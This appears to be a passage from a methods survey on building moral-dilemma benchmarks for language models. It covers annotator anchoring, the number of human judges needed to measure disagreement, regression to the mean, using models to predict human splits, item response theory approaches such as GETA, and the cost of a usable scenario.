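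The differences are statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the details make their task distinct from earlier ones with short scenarios. But the differences are small, and the human text was slightly easier for two of the three kinds of question. The test is also weak evidence about realistic detail in general, because a description of what Character A values nearly determines the answer, however long the case is. Detail should matter more if models have to judge the case themselves.

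*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found a much larger effect, but from rewriting scoring criteria rather than scenarios. The average score of three strong models rose from 58.5 to 96.3 on 5,043 criteria whose wording changed, and went from 87.0 to 86.8 on 6,407 that stayed the same. The unchanged criteria act as a control, so the increase must come from the rewriting.

According to the paper, the old wording had prevented good answers from getting credit. That is plausible, but the new criteria might also be too lenient. Two small models improved even more, from 54.1 to 94.4, and all five models score between 94.2 and 96.5 on the rewritten criteria. Criteria that nearly every answer meets are of little use for comparing models. A large change after rewriting shows that wording matters, but it doesn't show which version is better.

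A similar experiment on scenarios would need separate groups for language corrections and substantive rewrites, since the two may have different effects.

### What editors keep from the draft

People who start from a draft tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this in an experiment with 410 annotators, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a model and others saw none. The annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but most groups of them felt more confident. They followed the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose.

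Although the task was labelling rather than rewriting and did not concern morality, the result gives teams a good reason to hide the generator's intended answer from reviewers, as in *MORABLES* and CLASH. Reviewers who see that the intended answer is for Emma to report Mark may be swayed towards it, and the generator may then score well on an answer key that appears to reflect human judgment.

Editors who aren't shown the answer still see the plot. An editor given the Emma scenario will probably try to improve the story about an accountant and her friend without asking whether the dataset needs another one. Showing editors several similar drafts together would make the repetition visible, and they could be allowed to discard most of the drafts.

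Human inspection can also leave a model's framing unchanged. One CLASH case concerns a psychiatrist who wonders whether a transgender teenager is hiding her anxieties because he may soon control her access to hormone treatment. GPT-4o's scheme turns this into a conflict between reducing healthcare disparities and protecting the therapeutic relationship. Both values are present in the case, but the doubt about what the patient feels is missing. The inspectors could improve the wording of the two reasons, but the format always required one for the action and one against.

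Editors may also use a language model, especially if they are paid by the item. The text would then pass through a second generator, but the dataset's description would credit a person. Recording each edit as it happens makes such use easier to detect, and the editing tool that Chakrabarty and colleagues built keeps such a record.

Editors' own moral views are harder to deal with. *MORABLES* updated morals that reflected outdated values, which required deciding which values were outdated. Hao and colleagues looked for annotators with no obvious value biases and required them to agree closely with expert labels. The agreement requirement makes the annotations more consistent but also selects people who share the experts' outlook.

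Such views can affect a scenario without making it less realistic. An editor who thinks that friends deserve some leniency might add the unpaid van repair, while a stricter one might add that Mark has done this before. Models would probably seem harsher on the second version. If two editors rewrote the same drafts independently, a team could see how much a model's score depends on the editor.

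## Can human disagreement set the difficulty?

Only other people's judgments can show whether an editor has made a dilemma harder to decide. If 60 of 100 readers choose one option, a team has measured how much people disagree and can check whether a model's answers split the same way. This method suits contested scenarios, but it requires far more judges than most moral datasets have used, and readers can also disagree because a scenario is badly written.

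### Scoring a model against the split

A team first shows each scenario to many people, who answer independently, and calculates the share who chose each option. It then selects a balanced set of clear and contested scenarios. Finally, it runs each model many times on every scenario and compares how often the model chose each option with how often people did.

Written as a formula, the distance between them is:

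distance = ½ × sum over all options of |human share − model share|

Take the earlier case in which 60% of people would give Mark a day to withdraw his false claim and 40% would go to the manager at once. A model that always recommends giving him the day has a distance of ½ × (|60 − 100| + |40 − 0|) = 40 points. The table compares it with three other models:

| Model's answers (a day / the manager) | Answers that match the majority | Distance |
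|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100% | 40 points |
| 60 / 40 | 60% | 0 points |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 10 points |
| 40 / 60 | 40% | 20 points |

The first model has the best score if the majority's choice is the answer key and the worst score if the whole split is.

The set needs both clear and contested scenarios because a model can do well on one kind by using a fixed strategy. A model that answers at random is only 5 points off when people divide 55/45, but 45 points off when they divide 95/5. A model that always picks the majority answer is 45 points off in the first case and 5 in the second. Reporting the distance separately for each level of agreement reveals both strategies.

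The distance also depends on the sampling temperature. All ten models in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* came closer to people's splits at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats the same answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the average distance fell from 34 points to 25. The higher temperature made its answers more varied but added no knowledge of the dilemmas. A person who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets a single reply, so a model can match the split over 100 runs and still give each user a one-sided answer.

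### How many judges does a split need?

Three judges will all agree 25% of the time on an item that divides people exactly in half (2 × 0.5³). They will disagree 48% of the time on an item on which 80% of people agree (1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³). A team that keeps only the items on which its three judges disagree will therefore lose a quarter of the evenly divided items and keep almost half of those with 80% agreement.

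For a margin of error of 10 points at the usual 95% confidence level, an evenly divided item needs about 96 judges:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

A margin of 5 points takes four times as many, about 384.

Too few judges also make good models look worse than they are. Suppose a model reproduces a true 60/40 split exactly. If the human split is estimated from five judges, the model will appear to be 17 points off on average. With 100 judges, it will appear to be about 4 points off.

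In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested this with existing ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness. They simulated one model that answered like the human raters and another with 30% of its answers scrambled, then worked out how many ratings a test needed to tell the two apart. Datasets usually have three to five ratings per item. On the safety and offensiveness data, measures based on whole distributions mostly worked best with 40 to 100. Fewer were usually enough for toxicity. None of the items were moral dilemmas, but the same sampling problem applies to dilemmas.

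With that many ratings per item, some of these measures needed only 1,000 ratings in total, or 10 to 25 items. That can be enough to tell a good model from a bad one, but it is too few to cover many kinds of moral situation.

The evidence is mixed on whether a fixed budget should go to more items or more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. But in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The two studies had different aims. For a ranking, errors partly cancel out across items, so more items help. A team that wants to know how people divide on a particular dilemma has to ask many people about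 that dilemma.

It also matters whether the same people judge every item. Pandita and colleagues found that a test needs more ratings once the analysis accounts for this overlap. If the same dozen people judge every scenario about Emma, one very lenient judge shifts all the splits in the same direction.

### Why evenly split items become less even

Suppose a team has 1,000 drafts, and people would split 50/50 on 200 of them and 80/20 on the other 800. The team asks ten judges about each draft and keeps those where four to six judges choose the first option.

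About 131 of the evenly divided drafts will pass, and so will about 96 of the 80/20 drafts, because they happened to get unusual groups of judges. The team now has 227 scenarios that all look close to even. If it asks 100 new people about each one, the 96 will split roughly 80/20, and the set will prove less contested than it seemed.

This is regression to the mean. Choosing items for an extreme result also selects for the errors that helped produce it, and those errors don't recur in a new sample. The effect is strongest with few judges and few truly contested drafts. If the team had asked 100 judges at the start and kept drafts with 40 to 60 votes for the first option, about 193 of the evenly divided drafts would have passed, and almost none of the others would have.

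Asking 100 people about every draft is expensive, so a team can use a small first group to choose the items and a larger second group to measure the splits. The published splits should come only from the second group, because adding the first group's votes brings back some of the error.

### MoralChoice: ambiguity without a measured split

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* checked the 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios of MoralChoice differently. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 drafts for the low-ambiguity set. After a manual review, three annotators judged whether each scenario had one clearly preferable action, and the team removed those that a majority found ambiguous. All three annotators agreed 90% of the time.

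For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each of ten moral rules such as "do not deceive". They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, to generate 2,000 more, and asked it to include a detail that made breaking the rule more attractive. They then reviewed the drafts and removed some, including any they considered unambiguous. Annotators marked which rules each action broke but were not asked which action was preferable, so the label "high ambiguity" rests on the researchers' judgment.

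Some of these scenarios may not divide people much. In one, a friend offers to write a student's final paper for money, and the student can refuse or pay. Few people would defend paying, even though some students would be tempted.

The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to ambiguity. Descriptions average 36 words in the high-ambiguity set and 15 in the low-ambiguity set, and each set was written by a different model or models. If a model's answers are more uncertain on the high-ambiguity scenarios, length or style could be part of the reason.

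One of the study's main findings is hard to interpret without data on how people divide on the same scenarios. Most of the 28 models were uncertain on the high-ambiguity scenarios, but several, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, usually had a clear preference, with answers divided about 80/20 on average. Those models are too decisive if people divide 50/50, but they match people well if people also divide 80/20 in the same direction.

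Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, reused the high-ambiguity set after removing 136 of its 680 scenarios. In 42 of these, the annotators had not agreed on whether at least one of the actions broke the rule. In the other 94, they had agreed that both actions broke it or that neither did. Removing them makes the rule labels more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the remaining 544 scenarios are contested, because people can agree that lying breaks the rule against deceiving and still disagree about whether to lie.

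The only hint about the whole set comes from models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) had five model personas with different ethical theories judge reworded versions of 657 scenarios. On only 218 did the personas have opposing preferences that stayed the same across rewordings.

Sauter and Schirmer surveyed a small sample of 132 people on 20 scenarios, each of which had a basic version and three with a small change. In a scenario about saving hostages by killing a gang leader, one version mentioned the further crimes this could prevent, another described the hostages' screams, and a third made the hostages the reader's own family. On average, such changes raised the share of people choosing to break the rule by 8, 11 and 12 percentage points respectively. How people split on a scenario therefore depends on its wording, so a team that edits a scenario after measuring the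 split has to measure it again.

The researchers also sorted the 20 basic scenarios by whether people mostly kept the rule, mostly broke it or were divided (40% to 60% choosing each action). The best of the 22 models, GPT-4o-mini, matched people's category in 13 scenarios. But at most about 33 people judged each version, which gives a margin of error of 17 percentage points, so some scenarios may be in the wrong category.

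### One hundred DailyDilemmas items and three annotators

*DailyDilemmas* came without human choices, but Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) later collected some for 100 of its items, which they adapted for a test of fairness in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. GPT-4 rewrote the items in the third person with neutral words for people's roles, and the researchers reviewed the rewrites. Three annotators then chose between the two actions in each dilemma.

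Agreement was low, with a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.32. The annotators then read a negative consequence of each action and chose again, which raised kappa only to 0.36.

The published agreement between pairs of annotators implies that all three annotators made the same first choice on 49 items and split two to one on the other 51. Three annotators are too few to show whether half of the items are contested, because very different sets of items can produce nearly the same counts. If people agreed 80/20 on every item, three annotators would be unanimous on about 52 of them. If people instead divided evenly on 68 items and agreed completely on the other 32, three annotators would be unanimous on about 49.

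The study is more informative about why the annotators disagreed. They also marked which action was better for a particular person in the dilemma, and they agreed almost perfectly (kappa of 0.92). In one item, a teacher sees a colleague and close friend bullying students. Staying silent is clearly better for the friend, whatever the teacher ought to do. Confusion about the basic situation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, though the annotators may still have imagined different facts, such as how bad the bullying was.

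### Real dilemmas with many verdicts

Forum posts can supply many more judgments per item. Scruples (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), an early large collection of this kind, has about 20 judgments per dilemma, which gives a margin of error of around 22 points when the judgments are evenly divided. Later studies often reduced such judgments to the majority view or the most upvoted comment, which hides the disagreement.

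The Moral Dilemma Dataset from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* keeps the full distribution of human judgments for each dilemma. It has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, about 32 per dilemma, on whether the person who posted the dilemma behaved acceptably. The dilemmas fall into five groups of nearly equal size by level of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

The team asked each model about each dilemma once for every human judgment of it. The models' answers were close to people's only where consensus was high. In the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models were about 34 points off, and they often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable". A panel combining all ten models did slightly better, at about 30 points off. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

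Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if a model always gives the majority's answer, its distance from the human answers equals the minority's share, which grows as people become more divided. The finding shows that the models were too decisive, but it doesn't show that they understood the divided dilemmas less well.

The overall averages are also close to what two simple strategies would score. The GPT models averaged 23 to 25 points across all dilemmas, and the panel averaged 22. By a rough calculation, a model that always sided with the majority would average about 25 points on these five equal groups, as would a model that tossed a coin.

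Three features of the data could also affect the result:

- With 32 judgments, the margin on an evenly divided dilemma is 17 points, but each group is only 10 points wide. Many dilemmas probably belong in a neighbouring group, and some in the most divided group would look less even if the team asked more people.
- People judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings by GPT-4o-mini. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retellings changed more than a fifth of models' verdicts, so some of the gap may come from the difference in text.
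- The team kept only the votes that the poster was or wasn't at fault. It dropped the small number that blamed everyone or no one, or that asked for more information.

Forum users can also read earlier comments before they vote, and *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* suggests that this matters. The researchers selected 135 posts with at least 50 verdicts each and 54,827 verdicts in total. They deliberately included many divided cases, and in 105 of the posts the minority made up 30% to 50% of the verdicts. Then 2,159 participants each judged two of the dilemmas, and some of them saw how the forum had divided before answering again.

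Among people who saw the split, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning the person changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% among people who did not see it. Judgments weakened more often among people who learned they were in the minority (27.3%) than among those in the majority (7.9%). If forum users react the same way, early comments may pull later votes towards the majority, making the final split more lopsided than it would have been if people had judged separately. Several hundred votes that influenced one another also contain less information than the same number of independent votes.

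The experiment offers a way to check this. Participants gave their first answers, about 32 per dilemma, before they saw any votes. Comparing these answers with the forum's verdicts would show how far the two differ, though some of the difference would come from who took part.

### Why people disagree

*GAIN* (2026), a benchmark on decisions under imperfect norms, asked annotators whether to comply with a norm, deviate from it or pass the decision on. Agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, where 0 is chance. The paper treats this as confirmation that the scenarios were genuine dilemmas. They may be, but annotators who clicked at random would also have produced an alpha near 0.

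Follow-up questions can help to separate the possible causes. Suppose people divide over whether Emma should hand Mark's claim back to him or show it to the manager:

| Cause | How it could arise | Follow-up | If confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Judges weigh loyalty to Mark and honesty towards the firm differently | What mattered most in your choice? | Keep the item as contested |
| Unclear text | Some take "hand it back" to mean that Emma pays Mark | What would Emma do under each option? | Rewrite the option and measure again |
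| Missing facts | Some assume that the firm really owes Mark for the van, and others assume he is lying | What did you assume about the debt? Would knowing the truth change your answer? | State the fact and measure again |
| Careless answers | Some judges click without reading | What does Mark want Emma to do? | Remove those judges' answers and keep the item |

Judges should make their choice before they see the follow-up questions, since a question about the van could itself change their minds.

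Their explanations are useful but not always accurate, because people may invent reasons afterwards. A stronger test for missing facts is to show new judges two versions of the scenario, one in which the firm's records confirm the debt and one in which they show that the firm has already paid Mark. If 55% of people would hand the claim back in the original, but 85% would in the first version and 15% in the second, different assumptions probably caused most of the disagreement. If people still divide almost evenly in both, the disagreement is probably about values. People must agree more once they know the facts, not just change their answers, because the debt could matter to everyone and still leave them divided.

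Careless answers pull splits towards 50/50. If one judge in five answers at random, an item on which everyone else agrees will look like 90/10, and a true 90/10 item will look like 82/18. With good recruitment the problem may be small. In the study of 135 forum posts, 2,159 of the 2,171 people who finished passed at least two of the three attention checks. But these checks catch people who don't read, and someone can read a scenario carefully and still misunderstand it.

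Another simple way to find missing facts is to offer "I can't tell without knowing more" as an answer. Reddit users already have that option, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* and *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* both excluded those votes when calculating the splits. A team choosing which scenarios to repair could treat such votes as a warning that facts are missing.

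### Whose judgments count?

A split in judgments describes only the people who gave them, and neither Reddit's users nor MoralChoice's annotators represent everyone who will ask a model for advice. Reddit's users are willing to discuss private conflicts in public. About 90% of MoralChoice's annotators lived in the United States, and three quarters were between 25 and 44.

An average can also hide a disagreement between groups. Suppose 90% of employees and 30% of managers think Emma should give Mark a day. With equal numbers of each, the overall split is 60/40, the same as if each group were itself split 60/40. A model that matches the overall split in the first case represents neither employees nor managers. To tell these cases apart, a team needs enough judges in each group, about 96 employees and 96 managers for a margin of 10 points.

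Who should judge the scenarios depends on the purpose of the test. For a workplace assistant, people who handle expense claims may be more relevant judges than the general public because they know what usually happens after a report, but their shared habits could also make them too forgiving of small frauds. For a chatbot with users in many countries, a sample of judges from one country is a poor standard, however large.

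Even a representative split shows only what people think, not which view is right. If 95% of a population approved of punishing a child for a parent's crime, a model that agreed 95% of the time would have a distance of zero from the human split. Items with a defensible reference answer therefore need reasons for that answer as well as votes. For contested items, the split can still show that a model leaves out a view many people hold.

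Pandita and colleagues note that teams often combine people's judgments into one label before releasing a dataset. Publishing each person's answer, with an anonymous identifier and broad background information, would let others recalculate how judgments split among the people their model serves.

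## Can models stand in for people in setting difficulty?

Measuring how people split on a scenario to within 10 percentage points takes almost 100 judges, and using models instead would reduce that work. Models are useful for finding confusing wording and moderately useful for predicting which scenarios people will disagree about. But people may find a scenario easy even if models disagree about it or get it wrong, and current methods rarely check for this.

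### Keeping the dilemmas that divide models

*Me, Myself, and π* tests whether models can predict their own choices. That prediction would be too easy if every model chose the same option, so the team wanted dilemmas without a near-consensus answer. Three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) each gave five sets of probabilities for the two options in every dilemma. The team averaged each judge's answers and kept a dilemma only if the three averages were far enough apart.

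Their measure of distance was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It starts by averaging the three judges' probabilities into a mixture, M. For each judge's probabilities, P, it then calculates the distance from the mixture:

distance = P(A) × ln[P(A) ÷ M(A)] + P(B) × ln[P(B) ÷ M(B)]

The divergence is the average of the three distances, and the team kept dilemmas that scored above 0.2.

Suppose the judges put the probability of giving Mark a day to withdraw his claim at 90%, 50% and 10%. The mixture is 50/50. The first judge's distance is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.37. The third judge's is also 0.37 and the second's is 0, so the divergence is 0.25 and the dilemma stays. Here are some other invented cases:

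| Three judges' probabilities of giving Mark a day | Divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 20% | 0.31 | Kept |
| 80%, 80%, 20% | 0.17 | Dropped |
| 65%, 60%, 55% | Under 0.01 | Dropped |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | Dropped |

The second case would score 0.25 and pass if the formula used base-2 logarithms, and the team doesn't state which base it used.

The last case is a bigger problem. If each of the three judges is split evenly between the options, the dilemma may well divide people too, but the filter drops it because the judges' answers match. The first case passes because one model disagrees with the others, perhaps only because its developer trained it differently.

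Models can also agree confidently on dilemmas that divide people, because they share many tendencies. Adding more models doesn't help much. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, a panel of ten models came only one point closer to how people split than the best single model, o1.

*Me, Myself, and π* reports no human judgments on its dilemmas. Some indirect evidence comes from *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), in which people and models decided whether passages of text were moralizing. Models agreed with one another on 43% of the moralizing passages and 24% of the others, while people agreed with one another on 22% and 57%. Spotting moralizing language is a different task from judging a dilemma, but the result suggests that models and people may not disagree about the same items. A direct test would have people judge a random sample of the 196 dilemmas that passed the filter and the 554 that failed.

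### Asking a model what people would say

A team can also ask a model to predict people's judgments. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 144 moral scenarios. Half came from earlier psychology studies, and the other half were rewritten versions that changed morally relevant facts, such as the harm done or the person's intention. A sample of 727 people, representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral).

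Four models' own ratings followed people's average ratings closely, with correlations from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. For difficulty, however, the average matters less than how widely people's ratings vary, which the team measured by their standard deviation. Three of the models also estimated this spread, how confusing people would find each scenario, and their confidence in their own rating. The table shows how these estimates correlated with the real values:

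| Model's estimate | Real value | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of people's ratings | Actual spread | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| How confusing people would find it | People's confusion ratings | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Confidence in its own rating | Size of its error | −0.21 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

None of these confidence scores has a strong negative correlation with error, as a good one would. GPT-4o-mini was more confident when its ratings were further from people's average. A team therefore can't use a model's confidence to decide which of its ratings to trust.

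GPT-5's estimates of spread are good enough for making a shortlist. If a team kept the half of its drafts with the widest predicted spread, by a rough calculation about 68% of them would belong in the more divisive half, compared with 50% if the team chose at random. People would still have to judge the shortlist, because nearly a third of it would be wrong.

Ratings can also be widely spread without people being evenly split on whether an act is wrong. People who rate an act −4 and people who rate it −1 are three points apart, but they all think it is wrong. The correlations are based on ratings of how moral something was, so they may be different for dilemmas in which people choose between two actions.

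Confusing scenarios had a wider spread of human ratings (a correlation of 0.38), so a shortlist based on predicted spread will include some badly written drafts. GPT-5's estimates of confusion could help to remove them, but the 0.81 correlation for those estimates may overstate their accuracy. The 204 scenarios in that analysis included some very odd ones, such as one in which "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They came from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*.

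These odd scenarios also weaken that study's conclusion that models fail to follow changes in meaning. People found its reworded scenarios much more confusing than the originals. Once Dillion and colleagues accounted for confusion and for the spread of human ratings, models were no longer significantly worse on the reworded versions. But the study had only 30 pairs of scenarios, so a moderate gap is still possible.

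#### How to ask

Many researchers ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat the answers as if they came from different people. Dillion and colleagues asked 500 times per scenario, and this was among the least accurate ways to estimate the distribution of human ratings. Asking the model directly for the share of people who would choose each rating, or for the average and spread of the ratings, usually worked better.

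The best wording depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when it estimated the shares directly, while Qwen3 32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better with averages and spreads. A model may be able to estimate roughly how people divide even if its own answers hardly vary. A team should ask the model for the human distribution to predict difficulty, but it still has to look at the model's own answers to learn what users will hear.

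#### Predictions for other countries

Predictions were less accurate outside the American sample. On survey questions about family life from 32 countries, GPT-4.1's estimates of each country's average answers correlated at 0.60 with the real averages. Its errors were among the smallest for the United States and among the largest for Japan.

Models can also miss disagreement between countries. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), models' moral scores varied less from country to country than people's answers in two international surveys. Homosexuality was one of the most divisive topics in both surveys, but two older models, Qwen and BLOOM, ranked it among the topics with the most agreement. A team that used such predictions to choose which scenarios to send to human judges would leave out some of those that most need them.

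### Estimating difficulty from right and wrong answers

Exam designers have a more formal way to measure difficulty, called item response theory. It estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from a table of who answered what correctly. A common version uses this formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−c(a − b)))

Here a is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and c is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. These examples compare a weaker model (a = 0) with a stronger one (a = 1):

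| Item | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty, low discrimination (b = 0.5, c = 1) | 38% | 62% |
| Medium difficulty, high discrimination (b = 0.5, c = 4) | 12% | 88% |
| High difficulty, low discrimination (b = 2, c = 1) | 12% | 27% |

The second item separates the two models best. The formula also shows which item to ask next. An item is most informative when the test-taker has an even chance of getting it right, so an adaptive test chooses items whose difficulty is close to the current estimate of ability. For items with equal discrimination, one that a model has a 90% chance of passing provides only about a third as much information as one it has a 50% chance of passing.

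The method requires a right answer, which a contested moral scenario doesn't have. Also, b measures difficulty only for those who took the test, so if they were all models, it doesn't measure how difficult the item is for people.

#### GETA

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, used this theory to generate test items about social bias, ethics and toxicity. They began with 15,000 items from existing datasets, and all 5,000 of the ethics items came from ETHICS. Eight models from 2023 and early 2024 took the test. The system, called GETA, works in rounds:

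1. It estimates each model's "value conformity", which takes the place of ability in the formula.
2. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B writes 100 new items for each model, aiming for a difficulty equal to that estimate.
3. All eight models answer the new items, and GETA estimates how difficult the items really were.
4. The ten items closest to the target update the model's score. Items that missed the target by a wide margin become training data for the generator.

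After ten rounds, each model's score rests on about 150 items, including the 50 it started with.

The team validated these scores by correlating them with other measurements of the same models, then rescaling the correlations to run from 0 to 1. GETA scored 0.89 for agreement with public safety leaderboards and 0.79 with other datasets. Without the generator, using only existing items, the figures were 0.86 and 0.83. With eight models, neither difference means much.

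Five people with experience in AI safety also compared the models' answers, two models at a time. GETA's scores matched their rankings better than the alternatives did for bias and everyday morality, and came a close second for toxicity. This supports GETA's ranking of the models, but it is weaker evidence for the difficulty estimates because the annotators did not judge how difficult the items were.

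The answer key is another weak point, because classifiers trained on ETHICS decided which answers to the ethics items were right. The classifier for everyday morality was 89% accurate on the normal test set but only 66% on the hard one. A search for items that models fail will also tend to find items the classifier mislabels.

#### Writing questions to order

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tried to predict a new question's difficulty from its text, without first collecting hundreds of answers to it. They used 172 models' answers to questions from 22 datasets covering general abilities and safety. They also trained a generator to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it when the predicted difficulty was close to the target. For each request, they generated 64 candidates and kept the one whose predicted difficulty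 was closest to the target.

The average error on new requests was 0.15, which would turn an intended 50% chance of success into about 54%. But the same predictor had also rewarded the generator and chosen the winning candidate, so the generator could have learned to write questions whose difficulty the predictor predicts incorrectly.

The team also ran a more independent check by having 35 models answer generated questions in the style of a safety benchmark. For the eight models held out for testing, ability estimates from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with those from the original benchmark. This suggests that the generated questions measured something similar, but the correlation doesn't show that each question had the requested difficulty. No stage used human answers.

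### Building hard problems from easy parts

The methods so far search for difficult items or try to predict them. CHASE, the framework from *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025), instead builds difficulty into the items. It starts with a simple problem and its answer, then hides parts of the solution in a longer context.

In the maths version, the answer to the first problem might be that Jack has 4 pens. The generator adds that Jill has three times as many and asks how many she has. The new problem doesn't state Jack's total, so a solver has to work it out first. Two other models solve the added step, and the program discards it if either gets a different answer. Repeating this produces problems with up to eight linked steps, although each step is easy to check.

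The best of 15 models scored 63% on questions about long documents, 38% on code and 65% on maths. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so current models would probably score higher. The team also discarded many problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve, which accounts for some of the difficulty.

Discarding problems can't account for all of the difficulty of the CHASE problems, because Patel and colleagues discarded the same proportion when they simply prompted a model to write harder maths problems. GPT-4o scored 89% on those, compared with 60% on the CHASE problems. Of 100 problems written with the simple prompts, 34 also contained errors. However, Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some CHASE problems use unnatural language that is hard to follow.

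This approach could work for moral items with a defensible reference answer. A model could receive the firm's expense policy, a month of emails and the restaurant's receipts instead of one paragraph about Mark's expense claim. One email reschedules the client dinner from the 14th to the 13th, which clears Mark. Other models could check separately that the email gives the new date, that no other document contradicts it and that the policy allows the claim. The scenario would be harder and arguably more realistic, since real evidence is often scattered. But the added difficulty would be in finding the facts, so a model could fail even if its moral judgment were sound.

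CHASE is much less suited to contested items because no model can check the "right" answer to a question that divides people. Moral complications also don't build on one another the way steps in a calculation do. Jack still has 4 pens after Jill enters the problem, but a new fact about Mark can change how people judge everything before it. If his boss told him to claim the dinner as payment for fixing the van, most people might stop blaming him, and the longer scenario would be easier to decide.

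### Hard for models, easy for people

Tuning items so that models fail them is circular if those failures are the only evidence that the items are hard. One of the most difficult ethics items in GETA asks whether this excuse is reasonable: "I am justified in expecting my employer to fire me, because I stole $500." Most people would see that theft is a good reason to expect to be fired. The eight models got 63 of 80 answers wrong, answering that stealing is wrong and so can't be a reasonable excuse.

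The models could identify theft as wrong but apparently misinterpreted the question. The item would be a fair test of reading comprehension but a poor measure of how well models handle hard moral choices. Jiang and colleagues recognise that items hard for models may be easy for people. They argue that values have no absolute difficulty, so they define difficulty by how models respond.

The answer format can cause the same problem. Another GETA item describes a masked man who doesn't care whom he kills and asks for the virtue or vice in one word. GETA rated it harder than an item about a boy who stays home from a dance, although the killer's case is morally much clearer. GPT-3.5 answered "vice" three times out of four, which is true but doesn't name a trait.

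Truong and colleagues suggest a more general explanation, which they have not tested. A question may be difficult for models when it is unlike their training text. If so, a generator could make moral items harder just by using strange wording or unlikely situations, and a difficulty target would encourage these artifacts.

Rewording an item is a simple way to check whether its phrasing made it hard for models. For example, a team could ask whether someone who stole $500 from their employer should expect to lose their job. If models now answer correctly, the difficulty came from the phrasing. If they still fail while people find both versions easy, the models have a real weakness, but the item is still not a dilemma that people find hard.

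The opposite mistake, treating a dilemma as easy because models agree on it, is harder to notice. Truong and colleagues removed questions to which every model gave the same response, because those questions can't distinguish between models. This makes sense for comparing abilities, but in a moral dataset the same rule could remove a dilemma on which every model recommends giving Mark a day and people are evenly divided. The models are furthest from human judgment on dilemmas like this.

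## What does a usable scenario cost, and in what order should the steps run?

Measuring how people divide on dilemmas can use up nearly all of a dataset's budget. By the estimates below, models can draft and check 1,000 scenarios for about $700. Human rewriting and 100 judges per scenario raise the total to about $146,000, or about $31,000 at the lowest published price for a judgment. A late change can undo earlier work or make the human judgments out of date, so the order of the steps also matters.

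### The cost formula

A draft that fails a check still costs money, so the surviving scenarios have to cover the cost of the failures:

cost per usable item = sum over all steps of [cost of the step ÷ (yield of that step × yields of all later steps)] + judges per item × price per judgment

Suppose a draft scenario costs $0.13 to generate, $0.04 for a model to check, and $2 for a person to review. If the model passes half the drafts and the person passes 80% of those, 40% of drafts are usable. Each usable scenario then costs 0.13 ÷ 0.4 + 0.04 ÷ 0.4 + 2 ÷ 0.8 = $2.93. If the person reviews every draft before the model does, and the pass rates stay the same, each usable scenario costs $5.41.

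WinoGrande shows how much a strict filter can add to the cost per question. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.40 for each pair of questions and $0.03 for each validation, with three validations per question. That comes to about $22,000 for 77,000 questions. About 53,000 were valid, at a cost of $0.42 each. Only 12,282 remained after adversarial filtering, which raised the cost to $1.80 each.

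### Published yields and prices

Checks for validity usually pass most items, while steps that select for difficulty or disagreement keep about a quarter:

| Step | Dataset or team | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Format check, and whether the generator's explanation names both values | *Right vs. Right* | 94% |
| Crowdworkers label, revise or discard | WANLI | 91% |
| A solver tests whether the duties conflict | De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | 77.7% |
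| A researcher judges validity after automatic filters | Gill and colleagues | 72.8% and 88.7% |
| The generator grades its own drafts | Jotautaitė and colleagues | At most 43% |
| Keep items on which three models disagree | *Me, Myself, and π* | 26% |
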